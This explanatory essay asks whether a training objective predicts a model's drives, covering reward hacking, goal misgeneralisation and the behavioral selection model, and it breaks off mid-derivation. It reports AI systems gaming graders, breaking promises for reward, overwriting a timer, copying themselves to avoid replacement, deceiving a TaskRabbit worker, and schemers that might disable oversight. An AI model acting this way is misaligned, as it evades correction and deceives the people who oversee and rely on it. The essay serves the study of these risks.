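# Can the content of a training objective predict which drives a model acquires?

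## What would it mean to read a model's drives off its training objective?

Developers make a language model by repeatedly adjusting a neural network until its outputs resemble example text or earn high scores. The *training objective* is the standard that guides these adjustments, such as a reward function, a set of human preferences, or a dataset of example answers. People write the objective down and can inspect it, so they naturally hope to learn from it what the finished model will be inclined to do. Safety researchers would like this to work because a bad inclination is much easier to catch in a dataset than in a trained model.

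In coding, for example, developers often score a model's programs by how many unit tests they pass. These are small automatic checks that run the code and compare its result with the right one. Nothing in this reward refers to pleasing a grader, yet a model may come to act as if it wanted to please one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a late checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. When they trained it to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task, it broke an explicit promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when they trained it to believe that the grader rewards honesty. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya report a related change in a March 2026 post for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*.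 The rate at which the model remarked during alignment tests that it was facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over o3's capabilities training, which included no alignment tasks.

Many people think an AI system should not develop a survival drive unless people give it one. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection produced it. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reaches nearly the same conclusion, finding no reason to fear that AI will develop a will to live "unless, of course, we tell them to". Neither essay looks closely at how training changes a model. The strongest argument for the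 view does, and explaining it requires a little technical background.

### How a language model is made

Lambert's *Lecture 1* describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, the network processes roughly five to fifty trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting model does little except complete text. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a base version of Llama 3.1 completes the sentence with George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida.

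Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same training on a far smaller set of example answers, about ten thousand in an early recipe and about a million in a later one, until the model replies to questions instead of extending them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People, or now often other models, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, and the language model then trains to write answers that score highly. The RLHF objective usually also penalizes drifting too far from the model from before this stage.

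Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares a final answer with a reference or runs the trained model's code against unit tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, that most open reasoning models now use this method.

In reinforcement learning, the thing being trained is called a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing actions. Lambert's example is a thermostat that turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A language model is also a policy, and its action is to choose the next token based on the text so far.

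### What one update does

The simplest reinforcement learning algorithm for such a policy is REINFORCE, and the methods that labs use on language models are elaborations of it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it in this form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(G_t-b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

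- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward that a model with those weights earns. $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction in which to change the weights so that this average rises fastest.
- $\tau$ is one trajectory, here a prompt with the answer the model wrote to it. $p_\theta$ is the distribution such trajectories come from when the current model does the writing, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over them.
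- $t$ counts positions in the answer, from 0 to the last one, $T$. $s_t$ is the text up to that position and $a_t$ the token the model chose there.
- $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to that token. $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes the same choice more likely next time.
- $G_t$ is the reward collected from position $t$ onwards. $b(s_t)$ is a baseline, roughly the reward one would normally expect from there.

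The training program then takes a small step, $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ sets the step's size.

Suppose the model writes eight programs for one task and two pass the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the group's average is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each token of a passing program a weight of +0.75 and each token of a failing program a weight of −0.25. The update makes tokens in the passing programs more likely and tokens in the failing programs less likely, in proportion to these weights. SFT can be written the same way, except that it gives every token of the example answer a weight of 1 and doesn't use the model's own attempts.

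The argument for reading drives off the objective starts from the fact that only scored outputs enter the sum. A behaviour the model never produces contributes no term, and one that appears equally often in good and bad answers contributes positive and negative terms that cancel on average. On this view, training cannot build a wish to please graders, or to survive, unless the score depends on that wish, and anyone can look up what the score depends on.

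Most of this is right, but two details weaken it. First, in the simpler algorithms the score applies to the whole answer, and, as Lambert explains, every token in the answer receives the same weight. If a passing program gets +0.75, so does a needless comment in it, and so does a line of reasoning about what the hidden tests probably check. Training therefore pushes systematically on everything statistically related to the score, which includes most of what the score doesn't mention. Second, the same weights produce all of the model's behaviour, so an update computed from coding tasks also changes the model's replies in conversations that nobody scored, and the formula doesn't specify how.

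### Dispositions, drives and the evidence for them

The *surface content* of an objective is the behaviour it names, scores or shows, without any inference about causes or side effects. For the test-counting reward, that is "write code that passes these tests". A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave a certain way across situations, whatever produces it inside the model. A *drive* is a disposition to bring about some result, and it shows when the model switches to a different action because that action would now achieve the result. An *unrewarded* disposition is one that the objective neither names nor is meant to produce.

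None of these definitions involves feelings or consciousness, but they are still demanding. Lambert's thermostat has a disposition to switch the heater on in the cold, but it would keep doing so even if someone rewired the heater so that "on" cooled the room, so by this standard it has no drive for warmth. The promise-breaking experiment has the right form for detecting a drive. The researchers trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and trained another copy to believe the reverse. They then checked whether each copy acted on what the grader rewards or on what the leadership prefers. They made the two conflict because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that its developers want the same thing, and act to serve the developers.

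Much of the evidence people cite about a model's drives comes from sources other than its training objective, such as its answers to questionnaires. Those answers may have little to do with how the model acts elsewhere. In people, agreeableness is associated with flattery, and self-regulation with taking fewer risks. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' self-reports with their behaviour on tasks measuring sycophancy and risk-taking, and found those links weak or absent. So a model's endorsement of "I would resist being shut down" may show only how it answers questionnaires.

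A single alarming act is also weak evidence because the prompt may have produced it. A Quanta Magazine essay went back to the transcripts behind two famous stories. In one, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to get past a captcha and pretended to be visually impaired. The researchers had told it to hire the worker and had supplied the account and a false name. In the other, a chatbot facing replacement copied itself to another server after researchers had told it to pursue its goal no matter what and explained how the copying could work. Both episodes show that a model can do such things under heavy prompting. They don't show how often it would do them unprompted, or whether it would find another way if copying failed. The essay's criticism of the two stories is fair, but its wider conclusion, that today's systems show no evidence of goals of their own, does not follow from them and fits poorly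 with the later o3 results.

### Four things "unrewarded" can mean

People who call a tendency unrewarded may be describing any of four situations, and the argument from the update rule goes wrong differently in each.

The scoring rule may have rewarded the tendency without the designers intending it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker for arithmetic problems had a planted fault, so that it accepted wrong answers if they contained the keyword "python". After training, the model solved 0.6% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Milder versions occur in RLHF, where, as Lambert notes, reward models can give high scores to long, confident answers that help nobody. Strictly, these cases don't refute the intuition, because the behaviour was rewarded, and the mistake was to look at the designers' intention instead of the scoring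 rule. But even a perfect understanding of the rule would not have been enough to predict the result. The damage depended on how much the keyword raised the score multiplied by how often the model used it to begin with, and when the fault operated only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

Or the tendency may be *unscored but correlated with the score*. The standard example, which Højmark and colleagues also cite, is an agent trained on the video game CoinRun. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. The scoring rule was not at fault, since running right and missing the coin would have earned nothing, but the training levels never separated running right from reaching the coin. Someone reading the reward function would also have needed to study the levels to list "run right" as a candidate,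 and still could not have known whether the agent would learn that or "get the coin".

A third possibility is that the tendency is *useful as a means to what is scored*. Quanta Magazine quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton arguing that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will see that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, and so will derive survival as a goal of its own. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that people do not work like that: someone sent to fetch a cup of coffee does not begin by amassing resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. They disagree about how far real agents carry means-end reasoning, and the reward function cannot settle that. If a useful step turns up in training, such as opening the file that contains the grading script, the update strengthens it like any other part of a successful answer. But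 a model that reasons well could also work the step out on the spot, in a situation it never met in training. It would then need no push towards that step, so even if whatever is not scored gets no push, the model could still take it.

Finally, the tendency may have been present before this training began. Pretraining text is full of people who flatter, lie and beg for their lives, and a later training stage that doesn't act on such a tendency won't remove it. The drift penalty in RLHF even helps to preserve it. The clearest demonstrations concern ability rather than motive. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points but failed to do the same for other model families. Since a random reward has no content, the gain must have come from something other than the content of the reward.

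Researchers still dispute where the effect of random rewards comes from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) attributes it entirely to the choice of training prompts. That seems too strong, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two checkpoints of OLMo-2 the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and the outcomes still differed. The prompts mattered too, since a single checkpoint reacted differently to two kinds of meaningless prompt. The starting model also limits what training can add. According to *Demystifying*, a reward given only for full success cannot reinforce behaviour that the model never produces, but a dense and accurate reward, which also scores partial progress, can teach it.

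### What a successful prediction would require

With four meanings to choose from, almost any tendency looks explainable after it appears. If a coding model turns out to flatter its users, one can always find a fault in the scoring, a correlation, a use for flattery or a precedent in the pretraining text. A prediction only counts if someone names the disposition before it appears.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. A forecaster receives a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a named failure such as deception or sycophancy, and estimates the probability that the failure will become more common after fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tune the model and compare the result with the forecast. They count the failure as having emerged only if its rate rises significantly from the rate before fine-tuning, and by more than it changes when they fine-tune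 the model on harmless data.

Only about 22% of the failures in their test set emerged, so a forecaster who always answers "no" is right about 78% of the time without looking at the datasets. Raw accuracy is therefore nearly useless as a measure. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), is more informative, and lower scores are better. Always answering "no" scores about 0.22 here and always answering "22%" scores about 0.17, so a forecaster has to score below 0.17 to show any knowledge of individual cases.

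Some failures are more common than others whatever the training data, so a forecaster who knows only those base rates can do fairly well. To show that the content of the objective helps predict drives, a forecast also has to beat the base-rate forecast. Even then, Chen and colleagues measure each failure by how often a model picks the bad option in multiple-choice questions. A correct forecast on their benchmark therefore predicts questionnaire answers, and as evidence of a drive, those answers have the weakness that *The Personality Illusion* found.

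## Does rewarding a behaviour make a model want what was rewarded?

The simplest prediction from a reward function is that the trained model will want reward. Textbooks encourage this prediction by describing reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued, under the slogan "reward is not the optimization target", that this prediction confuses what reward does during training with what the trained model pursues.

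### Reward as a reinforcer

In the REINFORCE formula, reward appears only in $G_t$, which scales the update, and the policy may never receive its reward as an input. Turner concluded that reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led up to the rewarded action, and that these may have nothing to do with reward.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time an agent puts trash in a can. Just before each press, the agent's network has been processing the trash and the can, such as by recognizing a piece of litter and steering towards it, so the update strengthens those computations. If the agent later works out that the button causes the updates, it could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened a computation of the form "do whatever gets the button pressed". If it acts to keep rooms free of trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone,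 because pressing it would train the agent to press buttons instead of tidying.

Turner argued that selecting agents for high reward does not have to produce agents that care about reward, because it selects equally for everything that always comes with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people organize their lives around that. One objection rests on theorems which guarantee that certain algorithms end up with a reward-maximizing policy. Those theorems assume that the agent tries everything, which a real robot could not do without soon destroying itself.

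Turner made a claim about definitions and a prediction about trained systems, and people often confuse the two. The claim is that nothing in the nature of reinforcement learning makes a trained policy pursue reward. This is correct and follows from the formula. The prediction is that real systems trained with policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE will not come to value reward above other things. The formula cannot establish this because it doesn't specify which computations a network will contain. Turner proposed testing whether a system is a "reward optimizer" by checking whether it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

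### Two replies

REINFORCE is a *model-free* method, which adjusts a policy without building a model of the environment to plan with. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that a model-free method can still produce a policy that does plan, and that such a policy may well pursue reward. In Gwern's example, a machine has two levers, and the left one gives a reward of 1 while the right one gives 0. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so if someone stops the training and then swaps the levers. A second network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and is trained with levers that sometimes swap. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches to the other, even though its weights stay frozen.

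By the definition of a drive used here, the network with a memory has a drive for reward, since it changes its action when another would bring more reward. Gwern's example therefore refutes any argument that infers what trained policies pursue from the update rule alone. It is less relevant to Turner's prediction, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between the task and the reward. The result also depends on showing the network its rewards and on changing which lever is rewarded during training. Conditions are similar for some language models, such as coding agents that run tests, read the results and try again.

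Another reply is that algorithm designers might end up producing reward-maximizers even if no single update rule favours them, because they keep methods whose policies earn more reward in more games from less data and drop the rest. This is plausible, but researchers also select on scores. A policy that pursues red objects passes their selection as easily as one that pursues reward, unless they also test it in environments where pursuing red objects earns less reward.

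### Turner's reassessment

By late 2025, language models were often exploiting flaws in their scoring instead of doing the intended task. This behaviour is usually called *reward hacking*, and it was so common that many people thought it had refuted Turner's prediction. Turner answered that the term covers two things. A model that writes the expected test outputs directly into its program has found an unintended solution to its task. A model that overwrites its reward function, or searches for the input that gets the highest possible score from its reward model, is seeking the reward signal itself. Turner judged that nearly all the observed cases were unintended solutions, and stood by the prediction.

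Turner withdrew one supporting argument. In 2022, Turner thought an agent early in training would know nothing about reward, so an update would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Language models, however, have already read about reward, and about clever AIs that chase it, before reinforcement learning starts. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still forecasts that it won't arise spontaneously. The forecast fails if ordinary reinforcement learning produces a system that chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and that also tries to influence the signal itself.

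That last condition makes the forecast fairly hard to disprove. The o3 checkpoint that broke promises when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task would not count against Turner, because it did not touch any reward mechanism. Yet its behaviour comes close to what most people mean by caring about reward. The two kinds of hacking are also sometimes hard to distinguish. One commenter on Turner's reassessment recalled a model that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. It seems equally reasonable to class the timer as part of the task or part of the reward.

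### Why one reward fits several goals

If Turner is mostly right, policies seldom pursue reward for its own sake. They might still pursue what the designers rewarded, but the red object already suggests why they might not. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the standard demonstration, a CoinRun agent that learned to run right. The agent has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which in training lay next to the end wall. It earns 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level, and nothing for anything else.

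A policy of going right and a policy of getting the coin take the same path in every training level. If the path is safe, both earn 10, and if an enemy gets in the way, both earn 0. They have the same $G_t$ at every step, so they contribute the same terms to the update, and further training on these levels could not favour one over the other. If training arrives at "go right", the cause must lie in the network and the learning method, which may make that policy easier to learn.

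When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran past the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Because an agent may touch a coin by accident, the researchers also measured how often it would run into an invisible one. The agent missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so the coin had some influence on it.

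Even "go right" describes only part of what the agent learned. Its training method, PPO, builds on REINFORCE and has two learned parts. An actor chooses the moves, and a critic estimates how much reward to expect, which supplies the baseline $b(s_t)$ in the formula. The critic's estimate was high near the end wall and hardly changed when a coin was in view. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials that got that far, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The reward was for coins, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right.

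The agents missed the coin far less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and adding more such levels reduced the misses further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

### How rare the telling cases can be

These results could suggest that a little variety always solves the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show why it may not. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy costs reward, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A *proxy* here is something that goes together with the intended goal in training, like the right-hand end of the level. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly is optimal in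 all the other levels and can lose at most 1 in these, so its average return satisfies

$$V(\pi_{\text{best}})-V(\pi_{\text{proxy}})\le\alpha .$$

If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, we cannot rule out this policy from the average return alone. In CoinRun with 2% of coins moved, ignoring the coin lowers the average return by at most 0.2 points out of 10. The bound shows only that misgeneralisation is possible, and CoinRun agents did learn from that small difference.

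Some agents did not learn to pursue what they were rewarded for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, ordinary training had to include about 10% of levels with the cheese elsewhere before the mouse reliably went for the cheese. When the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% of levels with the cheese and dish apart was enough. Both tasks used the same reward function, one point for reaching the cheese, so nobody could have predicted the difference from it.

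Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly only on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so training uses those levels more often. When they calculated the best possible score exactly, the strongest version of this method worked at every nonzero share of such levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. With the estimates available in practice, the same method did worse than ordinary training on the most complex task. It also needs the reward to be correct on the rare levels, which designers may never have thought about.

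### Which proxy does an agent pick?

In that complex task, also from Langosco and colleagues, an agent moves through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

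Unlike the right-hand wall, keys were a means to the reward. When keys are scarce, an agent that hurries after every key does well, and it picks up keys earlier and more often than it gets the reward. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler or occurs more densely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar-looking failure in Atari agents trained on learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to fetch a key, and one agent stayed at the top of the ladder forever. The learned reward model gave points for standing there, so inspecting it could have revealed the problem, whereas in the maze the reward for keys was zero.

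"Simpler" is hard to apply in advance, as work on colour and shape shows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to find out why. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent trained on a yellow line can therefore detect it through either grid and earn the same reward. If the agent is then offered a yellow gem and a green line, one that relies on red will barely detect the line and will choose the gem, while one that relies on green can detect both and may choose the line.

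Of 100 agents that differed only in their random training seed, many chose the green line over the yellow gem and others chose the gem. The channel an agent seemed to rely on explained about half of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining competent. These agents shared a reward function, a kind of maze and a learning algorithm, so someone who had studied all three could have predicted only how often each preference would appear.

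Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, make more progress, partly because they also use the agent's training history. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained most of them in a second stage to reach a different object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw. After the second stage, agents still pursued what they had learned to pursue in the first. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the second goal's new feature less than it otherwise would have.

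Brown and Young predict these choices with a small model. Each object has a list of features $\phi$, with a 1 for each colour or shape it has and a 0 for the rest. Its value to the agent is $\phi\cdot Sw$, where $w$ is a list of ten numbers that change as training goes on, and $S$ is a fixed table of how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses them. If $w$ starts at zero, training on a goal object $g$ gives another object $\phi'$ the value

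$$v(\phi')=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi^{(g)}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi^{(g)}\rVert^{2}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means that the agent pursues its training goal more reliably. The second fraction measures how similar the two objects are to this particular network. To take invented numbers, suppose $S$ gives shape a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1, with no confusion between features. An agent trained on red crosses would then value a black cross at 4/5 of a red cross, and a red ring at only 1/5.

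After Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one training stage, it predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that used only the last objective did clearly worse. So a proxy can be forecast, at least in small mazes, but the forecaster needs $S$, which describes the network and has to come from experiments on similar agents. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, an individual agent may be harder to predict than Brown and Young's averages suggest.

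### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A wrong reward can also produce the right behaviour, as Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, with no new trial and error. Li and colleagues replaced the reward labels in such recordings with zeros, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. One of their tasks was to make a simulated robot hop forward as fast as possible without falling. Policies trained on the wrong labels often did much better than the policy that had made the recordings, and occasionally better than policies trained on the true reward.

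Part of the explanation is the algorithm. Recordings can't show what follows an action that nobody took, and an algorithm that guessed generously would chase imaginary rewards. Offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic and assume that unfamiliar actions turn out badly. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

$$\max_{\pi}V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c}(\pi)\le 0 .$$

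$V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the wrong reward $\tilde r$. The cost $c$ is 1 for any combination of situation and action missing from the recordings, and 0 otherwise, so the constraint requires the policy to stay within the recorded combinations. If every reward is zero, $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the same for all policies and only the constraint matters.

The rest of the explanation lies in the data. A recording of the hopper ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings show robots that stayed upright and usually moved forward well. For the wrong-reward runs, Li and colleagues also deleted the final step of each fall, so the data no longer included the fall itself. A policy that plans ahead to stay within the recorded states must therefore keep the robot upright. Plain imitation does worse because it copies recorded actions one at a time, including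 those that lead to a fall a few steps later.

The effect disappears when the recordings lack this pattern. In a running task called halfcheetah, every recording lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, and training with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The reward labels also mattered when the recordings came from a wide mix of policies, because the agent could stay inside the data in many ways and only some of them were good. Li and colleagues call the tendency a "survival instinct", but the agent is only avoiding gaps in its data, and it would treat falling as safe if the recordings continued after a fall. They warn that data can also be biased against the behaviour the user wants, in which case even the right reward may fail.

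This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to predict a model's drives from its training objective. The reward labels were wrong or meaningless, but the behaviour could still be predicted from the recordings and the algorithm's pessimism. The drift penalty in RLHF constrains a policy in a somewhat similar way.

### Do language models make the same mistake?

All of these agents are small networks trained only on their game. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) accepts that goals can misgeneralise to some degree but expects the problem to shrink as systems become more capable and meet more kinds of situation. On this view, a simple agent may hoard keys, but a system trained on text from nearly every field of knowledge is much less likely to. Thorstad notes in support that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests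 would be a mistake. When asked, GPT-4o rejected the strategy as inefficient.

The general expectation is reasonable, and variety did help the agents in CoinRun, but only the right kind of variety. The original levels already differed a great deal in layout, which taught the agent to handle new levels but not to want the coin. GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence, because it describes good play and comes from a model that nobody had trained with misleading rewards. A better test would reward a broadly trained language model for behaviour that fits two goals, then put it in situations where those goals call for different behaviour.

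Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran almost exactly this test in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They trained ten models from three families with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct choices and use of the requested format. Every rewarded choice was correct, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by always picking A. On new questions with the answers shuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B picked A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly what guessing would achieve. A copy trained on shuffled answers got about 67% right.

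Some of the models could still do the mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, calculated that one juice costs \$2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. A language model judge found that in about two thirds of this model's answers, the reasoning supported the correct solution but the chosen option was wrong. A stricter check, which looked only for the right number in the reasoning, found this in 19% of answers. Either figure weakens the argument from what GPT-4o can explain, because a model may work out the right answer and still not act on it.

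The larger models' results give Thorstad some support, since Qwen2.5-7B and 14B mostly kept solving the problems under the same misleading reward. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31% correct and picked A 94% of the time. The training was also much narrower than what Thorstad has in mind. It had one obvious pattern with no exceptions, and a developer who mixed in other tasks might never see this result. It is also unclear whether "pick A" is a drive. The CoinRun agent finds new routes to the right-hand side of unfamiliar levels, whereas a model that always answers A may only be repeating an action.

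The habit of picking A spread beyond mathematics. On 50 questions from other school and college subjects, the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs picked A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% for runs trained on shuffled answers. Mishra and colleagues also asked the model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B, so it was choosing by position and not from a preference for killing. After 200 further training steps on shuffled mathematics problems, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A.

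## Which unrewarded tendencies does optimisation favour?

A reward for correct answers could not distinguish solving a problem from picking A, and a reward for coins could not distinguish reaching the coin from running right. Both rewards did disfavour other policies, such as picking B or standing still. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) develops this into a general method of prediction. In this model, a tendency gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets the tendency selected. The designers' intentions matter only if they change what gets selected. A tendency's influence also depends on how likely it was to begin with.

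The model describes networks in terms of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside a network that affect its actions. Turner's example of steering towards litter is one such pattern. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would greatly change the network's actions in many situations. A motive is a pattern that favours actions the network expects to bring about a particular result. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motive" to summarise how situations lead to actions, without assuming that the network stores a goal separately.

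### The incentives of a coding agent

Mallen and Shlegeris's main example is a coding agent whose reward on each task is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model. Some of the tests are faulty and pass only if the output is wrong. They draw the consequences of the agent's actions as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent's code affects the test results and the reward model's score, which determine the reward. The reward determines how much the update strengthens the patterns that produced the code, and so how much influence those patterns have in deployment. Further arrows run from influence in deployment to whatever the agent could do with it, such as gaining long-term power or, in the traditional example, making many paperclips.

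We can predict how a motive will fare by finding its target on the graph and checking whether pursuing that target in training would increase the motive's later influence. Suppose an agent wants a high reward number in the log files. If it gets one by passing more tests, the motive gains influence, because passing tests also raises the reward that the update uses. If it edits the log file, the motive gains nothing. The same motive can therefore do well in a weak agent and badly in one that can edit files.

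Three different kinds of motive do as well as possible on this graph. A *fitness-seeker* aims at being selected, or at something that leads almost directly to selection. The best-known example is a reward-seeker, and another is an influence-seeker, which would give up reward if that helped it to stay in use. A *schemer* aims at something that selection makes possible, such as paperclips, and tries to get selected because it can't make paperclips if training changes its goal or nobody deploys it. The last kind is a mixture of narrow motives that together cover all the rewarded behaviour, such as motives to satisfy every test, faulty or not, and to write what the reward model scores highly. Parts of the mixture may be mere habits, like closing every bracket.

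All of these agents would write the same code during training. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen argues that seeing a model exploit a faulty test therefore reveals little about how dangerous the model is. A capable schemer might later disable oversight, since power would help with almost any long-term goal, while a model with a mixture of narrow motives probably wouldn't carry out an ambitious plan unlike anything in its training. By May 2026, Mallen judged in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that the misbehaviour of current models was still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembled fitness-seeking.

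Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that such hidden differences are real. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about frogs. If nearly all small black dots in a frog's surroundings are flies, a frog that snaps at dots eats as well as a frog that snaps at flies, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise inner aim, only a pattern of behaviour, and that training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. This is compatible with motives as Mallen and Shlegeris define them. The disagreement is instead about how far deployment will differ from training. The CoinRun agents behaved very differently when the coin was moved.

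The motive the developer wanted, to write code that does what the user asked, is not among the three. An agent with this motive refuses to satisfy faulty tests, so it loses the points for passing them. It also loses points whenever the reward model's scores conflict with the user's preferences. Developers can fix the tests or change the instructions to ask the agent to satisfy every test. If they do neither, selection works against the intended motive, and how much this matters depends on how strong the selection is.

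### The arithmetic of selection

For individual answers, an exact formula connects the strength of selection to its result. With RLHF's drift penalty, the objective for a single prompt is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

Here $y$ is an answer, $r(y)$ is its reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ is the new one. The KL term measures drift, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. A larger $\beta$ makes drift cheaper, so $\beta$ expresses how hard training pushes for reward. (Some papers attach $\beta$ to the penalty instead, which reverses its meaning.) The best policy is

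$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z(\beta)},\qquad Z(\beta)=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)} .$$

Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(\beta)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof. Expressing $\pi_0$ in terms of $\pi_\beta$ turns the objective into

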